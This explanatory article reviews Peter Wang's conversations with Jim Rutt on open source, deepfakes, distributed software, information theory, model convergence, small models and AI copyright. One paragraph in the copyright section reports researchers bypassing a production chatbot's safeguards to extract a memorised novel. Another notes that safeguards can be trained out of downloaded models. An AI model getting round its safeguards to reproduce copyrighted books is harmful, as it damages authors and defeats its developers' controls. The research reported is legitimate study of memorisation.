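# Peter Wang on the Jim Rutt Show: language models, copyright, meaning and civilizational risk

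## Peter Wang, Jim Rutt and their first recorded conversation in 2019

Peter Wang is a software developer and a co-founder of Anaconda, which supplies tools for the programming language Python to scientists and data analysts. Between 2019 and 2026 he recorded four long conversations with Jim Rutt, a former technology executive, for the podcast the Jim Rutt Show. They discuss open-source software, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), copyright, the feeling that modern life lacks meaning, and how civilizations can fail.

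Wang holds a physics degree from Cornell University and has written Python applications professionally since 2001. According to The Jim Rutt Show's notes on the first episode, he spent seven years building software for investment banks, high-frequency trading firms, oil companies and others before he co-founded Anaconda, then called Continuum Analytics, in 2011. He also helped found PyData, the community around Python's data tools, according to the programming podcast Talk Python. Between recordings, his post at Anaconda changed from chief technology officer in 2019 to chief executive in 2023, and then to chief AI and innovation officer by January 2025. By 2026 he also sat on the board of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit concerned with the social harms of digital technology.

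Rutt grew up in a working-class neighbourhood and started his first venture-funded business in 1982. He later ran Network Solutions, which registered most of the early internet's domain names, and chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico. Rutt was the guest on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 332 Worldviews* (2026), where he talked about his turn to complexity science and his advocacy of "Game B". Rutt's circle uses "Game A" to mean the present competitive, money-driven social order and "Game B" to mean the cooperative one they hope will succeed it. Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur and friend of both men, had set out the idea on the show in August 2019, two months before Wang's first appearance.

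### The four episodes

The Jim Rutt Show released EP 16, a conversation with Wang about the distributed internet, on 7 October 2019. *Currents 092*, on the "meaning crisis" and the choices that Wang thinks give life meaning, came out on 27 April 2023. EP 278, on AI and copyright, followed on 2 January 2025, and EP 343, on Wang's worldview, on 19 May 2026. The show's episode list, which runs to 2 June 2026, has no later conversation with Wang.

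The transcripts are not fully reliable. Three carry a notice that neither the show nor Wang has revised the text, and software produced the fourth. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 16* has "guns" where Wang clearly means GANs, or generative adversarial networks, an early technique for making synthetic images. In the transcript of Rutt's *EP 343 Worldviews*, Rutt's question to Wang about God appears under Wang's name.

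The two are also friends. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 092*, Rutt introduces Wang as a dear friend and explains that they agreed to record only the day before, after a phrase Wang used on another podcast stuck in his head. By the time of The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 278*, their regular talks have an entry in Rutt's calendar, something like "Peter and Jim try to make sense of the world". Rutt pushes back, sometimes hard, but the episodes are more shared exploration than cross-examination, so his letting a claim pass is weak evidence that it is sound.

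EP 16 is about 84 minutes long. Only the last 21 minutes deal mainly with the distributed internet named in its title, and the earlier part gives reasons for wanting one.

### Open source and its volunteers

Anyone may read, change and pass on the source code of open-source software. Wang has spent his career in open source, but in 2019 he thought the term was no longer useful. A company can publish code under a licence that meets every formal definition of open source, yet keep the copyright and let only its own employees change the official version. Wang wanted to defend something narrower, a gift economy in which people share code and build on one another's work.

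His model was the PyData community, whose programmers wrote modular libraries that fitted together and reused existing pieces, with none trying to do everything. Wang claimed that this had "out innovated capitalism", with a better return on each dollar than any firm could show. He gave no figures, and the comparison is unreliable because the cost leaves out volunteers' unpaid hours.

Those hours were also his main worry. Python had become a job requirement, so people whose salaries depended on a library would complain on its issue tracker to maintainers who were volunteers. Wang's starkest example was Heartbleed, a serious security hole in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web. He attributed the bug to OpenSSL being maintained by four people working part-time. But he also saw reason for optimism. If a few part-timers can create billions of dollars of value, software gives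 its makers enormous leverage, as if one medieval farmer cutting wheat a few hours a week could feed Paris. He returned to the subject on a podcast for Anaconda, asking whether an economy whose growth depends on a few volunteers can last.

The number of Python packages also made it hard to choose among them. Wang said there were about a hundred thousand, with no authority to vouch for them. Users relied on download counts and recent activity, which are biased against small libraries that no longer need fixing. Rutt suggested looking for a pile of unanswered bug reports as a warning sign. Wang replied that a very useful library might have the same backlog if it had suddenly become popular and had one part-time developer and ten thousand people asking questions.

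Wang said little about AI in this part of the conversation, and only discussed tools. He said the first burst of deep-learning frameworks was fading, and newer libraries were breaking those frameworks up into more general components for computing and optimization. He made his larger claims about machine learning when Rutt turned to deepfakes, realistic synthetic video or audio of real people.

### Deepfakes and "virtuality"

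Wang starts from a view he repeated almost word for word in 2025, that humans are "narrow band sensors" with a preference for structure. They take in little, compress it into patterns and remember the patterns. That worked for hunting animals in physical space, but worldwide networks now expose the same brains to a flood of artificial experience, which he calls virtuality.

Rutt doubted that this was new. Printers had put out fraudulent indulgences, early newspapers were full of advertisements for quack remedies, and email filled with spam, and each time people learned fairly quickly to filter out the worst. Wang gave two reasons to expect a different outcome. The first is that eyes and ears can use only so many pixels, frames and bits per second, and once a network can deliver that much, an artificial scene can look and sound as good as a real one. Attention then becomes scarce instead of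 bandwidth. The second is that online platforms can send each person a different message, whereas television sent the same one to a million people.

Rutt then said that he had worried a great deal about deepfakes a year earlier, but no major exploit had followed. "How do you know?" Wang asked. Rutt answered that forensic analysis could still catch deepfakes. Wang replied that the detectors would themselves be neural networks, and that forgers could use any good detector to train a better forgery. He added that a forgery doesn't have to be good. He recalled a man who had set up a fake news site as a joke on his conservative friends and became a significant source of misinformation, with nothing more advanced than WordPress.

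The detector argument is sound within limits. The question "how do you know?" is of limited use, since an absence of known fakes is consistent with either no successful fakes or many. Rutt made the more testable prediction that people would be less gullible in 2020 than in 2016, when a false story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump drew, by his figure, 20 million views. He conceded that defences would lag and that much harm could happen in the meantime.

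Later events support Rutt's view of the short run and Wang's view of the direction. No deepfake is known to have swung the 2020 American election. In January 2024, however, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Around the same time, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million dollars after a video call with synthetic versions of colleagues. The employee had suspected fraud when the first email arrived, but the call removed the suspicion. This is close to Wang's fear that people who have learned to be wary will still believe a fake that looks and sounds real, although neither case shows a deepfake deciding an election.

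Wang worried more about how people would react after a few such experiences. He argued that few would learn to inspect training data, while many would stop trusting anything digital and withdraw, giving up their part in governing a society that now runs on networks. He called these people digital vassals and the process speciation, by which he meant a caste system, not a biological change. Rutt thought withdrawal might be healthier than being duped repeatedly. He said people could organise face to face, as Italy's Five Star Movement had done through the website Meetup, and proposed that local groups with strong personal ties coordinate online. Wang liked the idea but doubted that in-person meetings could withstand active competition from digital media for the same people.

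Wang also objected when Rutt called the hybrid a winning strategy. He said the aim was to give people shared values and meaning, not to take anything over. Wang accepted Rutt's revised definition of winning, which was having enough safety to build Game B, though Rutt admitted that nobody yet knew what Game B would contain.

### Sensemaking without gatekeepers

Rutt observed that in 1975 three television networks and a handful of newspapers and magazines set the American news agenda. He doubted that gay liberation could have happened under such a narrow system, but said it kept out a lot of nonsense. He wanted to restore that filtering without the gatekeepers. He called this task sensemaking, his circle's term for how people, alone or together, work out what is going on and what follows from their actions.

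Asked for his own definition of sensemaking, Wang separated what people do from what they ought to do. He thinks "the vast majority" of people compress incoming information until it no longer clashes with the stories already in their heads, though this is an impression and he offered no data. They want to feel that nothing has surprised or offended them. Useful sensemaking produces a model of the world good enough to act on, which a person can then correct after seeing what happens. A new source of accurate news would therefore help less than one might hope, because many of its readers would still prefer a story that fits what they already believe.

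Rutt had a small example of something better. A hometown friend had emailed him that day to ask whether a story about federal gun control was true. Rutt spent five minutes checking and told him that it was. He imagined clusters of about 150 people, each with a few members who check things and correspond with other clusters, as the committees of correspondence did before the American Revolution. Wang agreed at once and supplied a reason why it works. In a human network most of the signal is in the trust between two people, so the same sentence from a stranger would have been worthless to Rutt's friend. The internet's designers built a computer network, which moves data and knows nothing of trust, and software companies then presented it to users as if it were a human one. (In 2026 Wang would return to broken sensemaking with an argument about joint attention.)

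Wang blamed money for the failure to build better tools. He said humane communication technology may be impossible to monetize on the scale that venture capital demands, even if the network can grow very large, as email did. He also thought wealth had made the software industry sloppy, which he called the culmination of a cycle of glut. Whole teams were rebuilding interface features that he had been writing in 1993, while one person had put together Minecraft in, by his account, six or seven days. Rutt replied that in a huge company even a small gain in efficiency is worth more than it costs, so firms pay for the work however silly it looks overall. When Rutt also offered Uber as a real innovation, Wang claimed only that progress was poor relative to the money spent.

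### Goods that cost nothing to copy

Rutt then introduced the distinction between rivalrous and non-rivalrous goods, which he credited to Hall. A ham sandwich is rivalrous because if one person eats it, nobody else can. A music file is non-rivalrous because a second listener takes nothing away from the first.

Markets handle non-rivalrous goods badly. Rutt's example was a pill that costs two cents to make and sells for 200 dollars. The pill itself is rivalrous, but the price protects its formula, which is not. Every patient who could pay more than two cents but less than 200 dollars goes without, although supplying them would cost almost nothing. At two cents they would all get the medicine, but no sale would contribute to the cost of discovering it. A market price can therefore either ration copies that need no rationing, as it does under patents and copyright, or leave the creator unpaid.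 Rutt acknowledged that advocates of the alternative had not yet worked out how to reward creators and pay for maintenance.

Wang responded that he would "do away with copyright altogether" and let public demand drive what gets selected and spread. He did not say how a novelist would earn a living, but by 2025 he was working on a licence meant to protect creators' livelihoods from AI, so at least his emphasis had shifted. He also wondered whether "non-rivalrous economics" was a contradiction in terms. Money, in his account, exists to let people trade with those outside their circle of trust. Open-source projects rely on reputation, which does not convert into a common currency because three endorsements from eminent programmers can mean more than ten thousand from students whose professor told them to click.

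Both men saw the same clash of incentives in social media. Platforms sell attention to advertisers, so they have little reason to add tools that would improve conversation, such as the shareable block lists Wang suggested for Twitter. Rutt said Facebook's revenue was 1.99 dollars per user per month, so a modest subscription fee could replace the advertising. Wang had once made the same calculation but given up on the idea. He said the figure in the United States and Canada was more like 15 to 25 dollars a quarter, and that was an average. Users willing to pay 100 dollars a year to avoid advertisements have more money and might be worth 500 a year to advertisers, so the company would lose more advertising revenue from each subscriber than it gained from the fee. Rutt replied that a cheap newcomer with no advertising business to protect could take those customers.

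### How the distributed internet was to work

Wang preferred to remove the expense that makes a platform need so much revenue. On most of the web, a user's device (the client) gets everything from a company's server. Each new user adds to what the company spends on bandwidth, storage and legal duties, so a successful service has to charge or sell advertising. Wang had realised that nearly everything he read or downloaded in a year, apart from high-definition films, would fit on a chip the size of his little fingernail. On an international flight, he had also been unable to move about 30 megabytes of songs from his phone to his children's iPad a few inches away, because the transfer required a distant data centre.

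His alternative separates using data from sending it. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person's posts, files and even applications sit in a folder on that person's own device. A long string of characters, generated cryptographically, serves as the folder's address.
2. The browser opens the local folder instead of calling a server. Edits go straight to local storage, so the application works offline.
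3. When two devices that share the folder can reach each other, over the internet or directly across a room, they exchange whatever has changed.
4. Special data structures merge the changes. Conflict-free replicated data types let two people edit separately and still end up with the same result, whatever order the edits arrive in. Merkle trees, which are hierarchies of digital fingerprints, let a device check that nobody has altered what it received.

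Copies may differ for a while but eventually match. Applications become thin layers over data that the user keeps, and a user who dislikes an application can copy its code and change it.

Wang was helping to fund two projects that did this. Dat was a protocol for sharing folders, and the Beaker Browser could open Dat folders as well as ordinary websites. Developers had already built chat programs and simple versions of Twitter and Facebook on them. Rutt asked whether any application was compelling enough to draw people to the platform, as the spreadsheet VisiCalc had drawn buyers to the Apple computer. Wang said there wasn't one yet. Earlier in the episode, Rutt had said that search is painful when everybody holds their own copy. Wang acknowledged that some central infrastructure would have to remain for speed and reliability.

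Beaker never got the compelling application, and its developers ended the project in 2022. Dat did better. Its core protocol was renamed Hypercore in 2020, and the company Holepunch later used it to build peer-to-peer chat and calling software. Paul Frazee, Beaker's lead developer, became chief technology officer of the social network Bluesky. In EP 278 (2025), Rutt named Bluesky among the distributed-internet projects Wang had been involved with.

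Bluesky achieved about half of the 2019 plan. Users' posts sit in signed collections that they can move to another host, and outside developers can build applications on the same data. But phones connect to servers rather than directly to each other, and Bluesky the company runs most of those servers. Email works in a similar way. In 2019 Wang called it the most resilient social network in the world, but complained that hardly anyone could run an email server any more. Bluesky has attracted millions of users, which no application on Beaker did. By 2025 Wang wanted to use it to try out licences that specify what AI developers may do with a person's posts.

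## What language models are, and which ones businesses should run

Wang had called the release of ChatGPT a Kitty Hawk moment, after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, and Rutt had often repeated the line. By the time they recorded EP 278 of The Jim Rutt Show in December 2024, two years after the release, Wang no longer liked the comparison. In *Peter Wang on AI, Copyright, and the Future of Intelligence*, the transcript of the episode, he compares language models to airships instead. Developers pour text into huge clusters of chips, much as builders once filled canvas bags with hydrogen, and get "some kind of conceptual lift" out of it. Nobody knows quite why it works, and the models have no equivalent of the rudder and ailerons that steer an aeroplane. Wang expected that within four or five years people would find the transformer, the network design behind these models,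 incredibly primitive.

Real airships had propellers and rudders, so a balloon would have fitted his description better. The mistake doesn't affect his point that models had become capable through sheer size, before anyone had a theory of them or fine control over them. Rutt thought the theory might be on its way. He compared the surge of new AI papers to the 17th century, when science began to explain techniques that builders and craftsmen had long used.

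### Narrow-band sensors and control systems

Wang connected theory to his older view of humans as narrow-band sensors who compress what they take in. A scientific theory is a very strong form of this compression, in which a few mathematical rules replace a mass of observations. The rules also let people work out answers where nobody can observe or experiment. Rutt's example was satellite navigation, which needs corrections from general relativity that tinkering would never have produced. Wang compared the move from observation to theory to a pilot learning to trust the instruments instead of flying by sight.

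Engineers made the F-16 fighter aerodynamically unstable, so a pilot can't keep it in the air even with instruments, and only a computer can correct it fast enough. Wang wants to revive the word "cybernetic" for systems like this, which sense the world, predict, act, check the result and repeat. He said much early computing was cybernetic, such as aiming anti-aircraft guns or steadying a battleship's gun against the waves. He believes that because people now think of computing as clicking on websites, they miss how many decisions happen in loops too fast for them to follow. He called the aviation term "fly-by-wire" a pleasant fiction that lets pilots feel in charge, and suggested that fears of artificial general intelligence begin around the point where information systems also become too fast for people.

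The "wire" in the term refers to the electrical wiring that replaced mechanical linkages, so Wang reads too much into the name. The older word is still useful. A chatbot that answers one question hardly counts as a control system, but an AI agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again goes through the whole control loop.

### Ten bits per second

Rutt brought up a paper he had got the day before. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human senses gather about a billion bits of information per second, while human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second. Rutt thought this explained why theory is valuable. Someone who can handle only a few bits at a time does better if each one calls up a large structure, as the word "complexity" does for him. Wang, who seems to have been skimming the paper as they spoke, called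 it "not even wrong", a physicist's phrase for a claim framed in the wrong terms.

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so 10 bits are enough to pick one out of 1,024. Zheng and Meister's first worked example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

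Each character of English text carries only about one bit of information on average, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Meister explained the result to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by saying that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Only differences that matter to the task count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key changes the text, while pressing the same key a little harder does not.

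Wang objected that the experimenters had asked people to choose between A and B, which limited in advance how much information could come out. His counterexample was the D-Day landings. In 1944 the Allies built a fake army to convince Germany that they would land at the Pas-de-Calais rather than in Normandy. Wang said that if someone had asked Churchill for a single digit, 0 for Calais and 1 for Normandy, the answer would have been one bit only for a person who already had all the context, because a lot of other information lay behind it. He preferred the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's definition of information as "a difference that makes a difference".

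Zheng and Meister use the measure devised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which counts how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. This measure partly accounts for context. A German officer who thought landings at Normandy and Calais equally likely would have got one bit from a truthful answer. If he had put the chance of Calais at 90 per cent, "Normandy" would have carried about 3.3 bits and "Calais" only 0.15. But Shannon's measure leaves out what the receiver does next. The answer "Normandy" could have led the Germans to move whole divisions. Bateson had this kind of difference in mind, although his definition gives no way to measure it.

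Rutt replied that both men were right. The Germans lacked only one bit, whether the army was fake, and their officers had studied war for years and would have known what followed from it. The answer would have led to a series of further decisions, each made by people who still think at 10 bits per second. He added that Shannon's theory should have been named for communication instead of information. Shannon did call his 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

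Rutt makes the stronger case here, partly because Wang misdescribes the method. Most of the tasks Zheng and Meister include offer far more than two options, though some are memory contests with strings of binary digits. For example, competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, which gives nearly 12 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10. Across all the tasks, the rates range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading and object recognition at the top, so "10" is a rough order of magnitude.

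The limit also applies to Wang's stack of context, because people have to learn the context first. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person absorbing information at this rate day and night for 100 years would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes. A stronger objection is that the tasks leave out unconscious processes such as walking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that counting unconscious processes could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

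### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Wang's view that information depends on context also shaped his thinking about copyright, where he compares a model to a password-protected zip file. Before discussing copyright, he introduced a paper on whether AI models built separately by different laboratories come to represent the world in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are images and sentences, and the hypothesis is that models recover the reality that produces them.

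A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation, and similar inputs get similar lists. Lists from two models aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours:

1. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and ran the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model.
2. For each picture, they found the 10 others that the vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption in the language model.
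3. They counted how many of the 10 neighbours matched and divided by 10. The average over all pairs is the score, where 1 means identical neighbours and about 0.01 is what chance would give.

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher similarity scores with vision models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more like one another. But the highest score between pictures and text was only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the difference unexplained. Wang told Rutt that the biggest models have "very similar" internal representations, which is more than a score of 0.16 can support. His examples were Claude, GPT and Gemini, but the study used language models with downloadable weights, such as BLOOM and LLaMA.

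Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation. The third, simplicity bias, interested Wang most. Training tends to produce the simplest solution that fits the data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with model size. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has room for a far more elaborate representation of a dog than one with 10 billion, but in Wang's picture both start from something like a small child's drawing of a dog, and the larger one adds branches for Great Danes and Pomeranians.

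Rutt, who says he hates Plato and loves Aristotle, would have called the idea Aristotelian. He found it unsurprising, because there is only one reality for the models to converge on. He meant mainly the social reality that people have recorded in writing and pictures, so his version is narrower than the original. Wang speculated that what the models share might be an intelligence held in language itself, and that people become intelligent by learning language, as a musician who plays from a score brings out music that Beethoven put there. His comparison points to a problem with this idea, since a score makes no sound without a musician. Vision models trained without text also grow more alike, so language cannot be the whole explanation.

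Later research has made the hypothesis more precise and weakened it for pictures and text. The best support comes from text-only models. *Vec2vec*, the method in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), translates one model's representations into another's without matched examples. It worked well enough to extract information about diseases from the stored representations of patient records.

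In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured how much of the apparent similarity was due to chance. Longer lists of numbers can look alike by accident, and deeper models offer more layers from which to pick the best match. They shuffled the pairings between pictures and captions and computed the scores again. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on how close. They too called their version "Aristotelian", but after Aristotle's account of relations, which has little to do with Rutt's reason.

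In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for shared neighbours among 15 million samples instead of 1,024, and one pair of models' agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may have the same neighbours only because there are no better ones. In a large collection, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Agreement held between models that handled the same kind of data, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text share broad categories but little fine detail.

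*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a wider kind of agreement. Its test links all the samples into one network by the shortest possible set of connections, and more capable models increasingly shared those links, though not the distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88 per cent of the shared links only join a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that 10 neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than 10 out of 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the collapse. Gröger's correction, they add, may have removed a real trend. They consider convergence of the whole structure still an open question.

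There is good evidence that capable vision and language models sort the world into similar broad categories, but not yet that they agree more closely than that. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical problem that would remain even if they did. If a pattern in a model responds to dogs, and also to wolves in poor light, correlations alone can't settle whether it represents "dog" or "dog or poorly lit wolf". Two models could agree perfectly and still share the same mistake. Rutt's modest version of the claim avoids most of this problem, because models that learn from the same human record could agree about the record whether or not it is accurate.

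### Small models and control

If much of what a model contains comes from its data, a business may not need the largest one. Rutt had just tried a small model, which The Jim Rutt Show's notes identify as Qwen2.5 Instruct. It has 32 billion parameters, while he estimated that the biggest models of the time had about a trillion. On three of his own coding projects, he found it as good as GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. But when he asked it who Jim Rutt was, its answer included plausible books he had never written and speeches he had never given. He estimated that GPT-4o's answer was about 99 per cent correct. Three projects and one obscure person make a very small test, but a useful one, because it shows that a model's skill in one area guarantees little about its skill in another.

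Wang thought small models were already good enough for many of the jobs they were given. He thought the largest models might be most useful for producing training data and tests for the small ones. He also expected gains from letting models work longer on each problem and check their answers with a calculator, a web search or a Python session. A handful of small models combined in this way, "10 raccoons in a trench coat", could look good enough.

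Rutt suggested that companies would want their own models because they don't trust OpenAI with their data. Wang largely dismissed this, since a company could already run OpenAI's models privately through Microsoft. He cared more about control over changes to the model. Suppose a bank uses a model to read loan applications, and the model picks up a bias against certain handwriting or against African-American English. Five years later, a regulator asks why the bank turned someone down. The bank then needs the exact model it used that day, so it can examine that model with better tools than it had at the time. An outside provider's model may have changed many times since, and Rutt said the providers changed theirs every day.

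This is a good argument for keeping a fixed copy, though Wang treats a model's size, where it runs and who controls its updates as one issue, when each can vary independently. Some open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download and run, are very large. Providers of hosted models offer dated versions that stay the same for a while, but they eventually retire them, so the bank could not count on having one five years later. To repeat a decision, the bank would need more than the model file. It would also need the application itself, the instructions it gave the model, the software settings and any documents the model looked up. Even then, the bank would see what the model did but would still have to work out why.

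Wang therefore stressed evaluation frameworks, which are repeatable sets of tests that show whether a model does a given job acceptably. The bank, for instance, could submit the same application in several dialects to see whether the decision changed, and repeat the test after every update. Wang said the first phase of AI had been about models and the next was about data, and he predicted that evaluation would separate trial projects from dependable systems. Evaluation is also the checking step in his cybernetic loop. He acknowledged that hosted models need such tests as much as private ones do.

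All of this concerns a company's control over its own tools. Wang did not discuss what other people might do with the same open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the downloaded copy.

### The forecasts two years later

By late 2026, cheap open-weight models were good enough for some work but clearly behind on harder tasks. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Amazon's new model passed 65 per cent of the tasks in the company's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, at ten times the cost. Ergo therefore costs roughly an eighth as much per task passed, but it fails more than twice as often. It saves money only for a business that can catch the failures cheaply, which again depends on evaluation.

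Wang had thought it "very much a possibility" that new designs would make hallucinations, the invention of false facts, go away, but they persist. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 per cent and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. With differences this large among leading models, a company cannot assume that the most capable one has the lowest rate.

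Both men expected models to improve quickly at coding. Wang said that his experience as an engineer still helped him, because he knew how to divide a project into pieces that a model could handle and he could check. "For now," Rutt answered, and told him to come back in three years. Wang agreed that the tools would be "shockingly good" by then, and they were in less than two. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.

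Wang did not expect software engineers to disappear, but he imagined two or three very senior people directing a group of AI systems, perhaps with junior staff hired offshore, and "a massive compression on salaries" for the rest. Rutt was already telling young people not to spend years perfecting their coding unless they were exceptional, and he expected philosophy and literature graduates to do well at instructing models.

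Early payroll data support the part about junior staff better than the part about pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), found that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, hiring changed far more than wages. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may explain some of the fall, and the data end before the most capable coding agents arrived.

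## Copyright and Wang's proposed licence for AI training

In EP 278 of The Jim Rutt Show (2025), Wang attacked developers' common defence that AI training is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He asked how training a model on an artist's pictures, then using the right prompt to produce a picture very much in that artist's style, differed from compressing all the pictures into a zip file and treating the prompt as its password. Later in the episode he said almost the opposite, that language models are not copiers at all, and he based his case for a new kind of licence on that view.

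His argument has four steps:

1. Copyright is a monopoly that governments created by statute. It lets authors stop other people from copying their works, so that authors and publishers have a reason to produce more.
2. It covers the expression of an idea, meaning the particular words, sounds or images, and leaves the idea itself free. Wang calls the idea the essence.
3. Language models extract the essence of the works they train on and express it in new forms.
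4. Copyright and fair use therefore cannot settle who may profit from the result.

American law supports the first two steps. The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights for limited times to promote "Science and useful Arts", and the Copyright Act excludes ideas from protection. Rutt complained that Congress had lengthened the copyright on existing works, which can't encourage anyone to create them. The Supreme Court allowed this in 2003.

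Wang's history is less reliable. He said the Statute of Anne, Britain's first copyright act, came about 150 years before the Constitution, but it came only 77 years before, in 1710. He also said software copyright began in 1976, after "a couple of Columbia law students" tested the idea, but the US Copyright Office registered its first programs in 1964. Two came from one Columbia student, John Banzhaf, and a third from the aircraft maker North American Aviation, which had applied before him. Rutt remembered that in 1982 entrepreneurs still thought software was mathematics and could not be copyrighted. Wang's errors don't undermine his point that each new medium forces lawmakers to look at copyright again.

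### Unprinters, wine and Flatland

Wang called a language model an "unprinter" because it takes in pages and extracts the ideas, reversing what a printing press does. He also borrowed a comparison from *Selling Wine Without Bottles*, an essay by the internet activist John Perry Barlow. Wang dated it to about 2000, but *Wired* published a version in March 1994. People buy wine for what is in the bottle, but a merchant can only control and sell the bottle. Similarly, copyright protects books and recordings because ideas are too hard to control. Wang said a model can extract the ideas and leave the original intact, like filling a glass from a 10,000-dollar bottle that stays full.

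The third image comes from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about creatures who live on a plane and meet a visitor from three-dimensional space. In this comparison, copyright is a fence drawn on the plane that stops anything moving along the surface, but a model can lift the value over it. Rutt loved the comparison. He had once studied the question for a possible software company and concluded that copyright law, as written, did not cover this kind of extraction.

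The Flatland picture leaves out the copying that a developer must do before a model can extract anything from the works, and copyright governs copying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training the Claude models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Copyright did protect the authors, but the settlement paid them for the way Anthropic acquired their books, not for anything Claude learned from them.

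The fair use test may also cover more than Wang allowed, because judges have to consider how the copying affects the market for the original. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copied a sentence. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing works. If Chhabria's view prevails, existing law can address the harm Wang had in mind and his fourth step fails, but Wang is largely right if Alsup's view prevails.

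### Is a model a zip file?

A rough calculation shows that a model can't be a zip file of everything it has read. John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate Meta's Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion parameters, could hold:

70 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 250 billion bits ≈ 31 gigabytes

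Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 60 trillion characters. Even if all of this were English and compressed to one bit per character, it would fill about 7,500 gigabytes. The model can hold less than 0.5 per cent of that. Morris and colleagues measured much smaller models, so the figure is only approximate, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 200 for the model to hold all the text.

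A model still has plenty of room to store particular books. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely they were to continue with exactly the next 50. For 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B would do so more than half the time. Luck can't explain this, because 50 tokens are about 200 characters, and someone guessing only from the general predictability of English would succeed about once in 2²⁰⁰ attempts. The figure was much lower for most books. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, it was 0.13 per cent.

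Commercial chatbots have memorised books too. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2026) bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and extracted about 96 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word. They extracted 77 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

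Wang's two descriptions can therefore both be accurate, but for different works. A model can act much like a zip file for a famous novel that appears many times in its training data. It keeps too little of an obscure novel's text for that comparison to fit, so "unprinter" is the better description there.

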